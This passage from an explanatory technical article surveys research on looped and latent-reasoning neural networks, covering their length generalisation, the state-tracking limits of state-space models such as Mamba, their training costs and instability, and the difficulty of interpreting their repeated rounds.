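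*Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines how one such model solves a problem whose steps form a graph. The researchers decoded the most likely candidates after each of six latent steps. Candidates near the start of the graph became prominent first, then deeper ones, then possible answers. When the researchers replaced an early vector with its single most likely word, the model took much longer to reach the answer. Disturbing the vector by a similar amount without reducing it to a word did little harm. This suggests that the vector probably represented several candidates at once, and that replacing it with one word discarded the others.

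The same models often got worse if they ran for all their steps. Later steps mostly reordered the existing candidates, and overturned right answers about as often as they corrected wrong ones. Chen and colleagues show how much better the models would have done by stopping at the first step that gave a right answer. That comparison is too generous, because using the right answer to choose when to stop improves the score even if the answers are only fluctuating. Their practical method is better evidence, because it stops without knowing the answer, using a small predictor trained to estimate how much progress remains. On one set of arithmetic problems this raised a Coconut model's score from 71.7% to 78.9%, and across the tests it cut the latent steps by up to 29%. The models were small, based on GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama.

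### Longer chains than in training

In two tests from 2026, a loop inside the network helped it follow longer sequences, but only up to a limited length. A patient person who can follow a ball through ten swaps can follow it through eighty, because the rule is the same each time, and a loop ought to give a network the same ability.

Kohli and colleagues trained looped networks on chains of facts, adding a link whenever the network mastered the current length. With eight rounds of four layers, a network learned chains of up to 16 facts. It failed on longer chains when it ran for eight rounds, but with more rounds it could handle up to 24 facts. Networks trained with four rounds or fewer did not improve with extra rounds.

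As the number of rounds increased, the network's margin of confidence in the right answer rose, peaked and then fell, which researchers call overthinking. The peak was lower for longer chains, so a smaller drop was enough for a wrong answer to overtake the right one. Varying the number of rounds during training slowed the decline but didn't stop it. This makes it hard to decide when a looped network should stop. Kohli and colleagues found that stopping as soon as the predictions no longer changed was often too early, and that waiting until the network was also confident worked better.

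Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, used a task almost identical to the five cups. Five people each hold a ball of a different colour and swap them in pairs, and the network has to say who ends up with which. The networks trained on 2 to 10 swaps, and the looped ones ran one round per swap. The figures show how often they got the whole arrangement right:

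| Network | 11 to 19 swaps | 20 to 40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| One looped layer | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Seven ordinary layers | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Four wider looped layers | 99.4% | 35.1% |
| Twelve wider ordinary layers | 38.1% | 0.0% |

On problems with 40 to 80 swaps, even the best looped networks did about as well as guessing. They had enough depth, since running four layers 40 times applies 160 layers, but the step they had learned worked well enough to repeat only a few dozen times.

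These results come from networks that received each swap as a single token. When each swap was a short sentence, the one-layer looped network either failed to learn the task or, with markers for each token's position, solved only 0.3% of the lists of 11 to 19 swaps. Ordinary text is more like the sentences, so a language model may gain less from looping than the table suggests. The networks also received the right number of rounds for each problem, which a general model would have to estimate.

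### Why most state-space models don't solve it

A loop along the text seems the natural way to track a changing situation, because each new token can update the state left by the last one. State-space models such as Mamba have such a loop and can still train in parallel. In each layer, the state follows a linear rule,

s(t) = A(t) s(t−1) + b(t),

where s is a list of numbers and the matrix A(t) and the vector b(t) come from the current token.

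In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), William Merrill and colleagues proved that the common state-space models, S4 and S6, can solve only problems in TC0, the same limit as a transformer. Assuming the usual conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1, these models therefore can't track five cups through lists of swaps of every length. Older recurrent networks with a nonlinear update can do this easily.

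The S6 rule used in Mamba shows why. Its matrix is diagonal, so it can only scale each number in the state separately. It can turn (a, b) into (2a, 3b) but not into (b, a), and the puzzle requires swaps. The separate scalings can also be merged into a few large products and sums, so the model can train on all the tokens at once and a constant-depth circuit can imitate it. Stacking more layers, with nonlinear steps between them, doesn't help beyond a certain input length, because the proof covers the whole network.

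This doesn't rule out every model that trains in parallel. Mozer and colleagues single out DeltaNet, whose matrices have the form I − βkkᵀ, where k is a vector. If k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2, the matrix is

I − 2kkᵀ = (0 1; 1 0),

which turns (a, b) into (b, a). Researchers had to widen the range of values that β could take before DeltaNet could do this, and the widened version is more powerful than a standard transformer. It can still train in parallel because these matrices can be multiplied in pairs, like the tables for the cups.

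That works only when each update depends on the token alone. In the harder puzzle, where the next swap depends on where a particular card is, the update depends on the state itself, so there is no fixed matrix to multiply in advance. A network has to take those steps in order. Mozer and colleagues mean this kind of tracking when they say that indefinite state tracking requires sequential training. *M²RNN* (2026) returns to nonlinear updates for language modelling.

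### The price of a loop

Large language models don't loop along the text mainly because the loop would make training sequential. A network that has to finish each token before it starts the next leaves much of a modern chip's computing power unused. Mozer and colleagues propose training a standard transformer first and adding the loop later, or looping once per sentence or block of text.

Loops over the layers avoid that delay but use more memory in training, because the usual method keeps every round's activity until the network has adjusted its weights. Geiping and colleagues kept only the activity from the last eight rounds of Huginn's repeated block. Memory use then doesn't depend on the number of rounds, but the training signal reaches the earlier rounds only indirectly.

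Repeating the same weights also makes a network unstable. A signal that grows 10% each round is about 21 times as large after 32 rounds, and one that shrinks 10% each round falls to about 3% of its original size. On large boards, the Sokoban network's plans faded with the original weights and became chaotic when the researchers made the weights too large. Huginn needed extra rescaling in every layer to train at full size, and it receives the original input again in every round. Kohli and colleagues started their networks with weights that left the activity unchanged, so that an extra round would do no harm early in training.

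The last drawback is that a looped model is harder to interpret, because a chain of thought at least leaves text to read, whereas a loop leaves only activations. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, tested how well a tool for translating activations into words works on Huginn and Ouro. One of their prompts asks about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, without naming Italy. In an ordinary 64-layer model, the tool could follow "Italy" across 39 layers. In Ouro, it could follow "Italy" within a round but not from one round to the next, although both rounds represented it. Ouro is trained to predict the next token at the end of every round, so each round seems to turn its conclusions into something close to words, and the next seems to rebuild them in another form.

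This affects control as well as reading. To change the content of Ouro's reasoning, Wang and Reid had to intervene in every remaining round, because otherwise the next round restored it. In Huginn, reading and editing both worked only over a distance of about two rounds. Wang and Reid also mention an earlier study by Lu and colleagues that found little evidence of an interpretable chain of thought in Huginn's rounds.

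Loops don't always make a network harder to understand. The Sokoban network keeps its plan in the same channels at every step, so once researchers had found those channels, they could read the plan. Ouro's predictions at the end of each round are also readable, and its developers report that these predictions agree with the final answer more closely than a written chain of thought does. But the predictions are draft answers and don't record the reasoning that produced them.

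Loops also add to a model's opaque serial depth. Huginn's 132 layers are only about twice the 62 of Gemma 3 27B, but there is no natural limit on how many times a model can feed vectors back into itself. A thousand latent steps would form one opaque chain of a thousand passes. Chen and colleagues traced a chain of six steps, and the models they tested did better when they could stop early.
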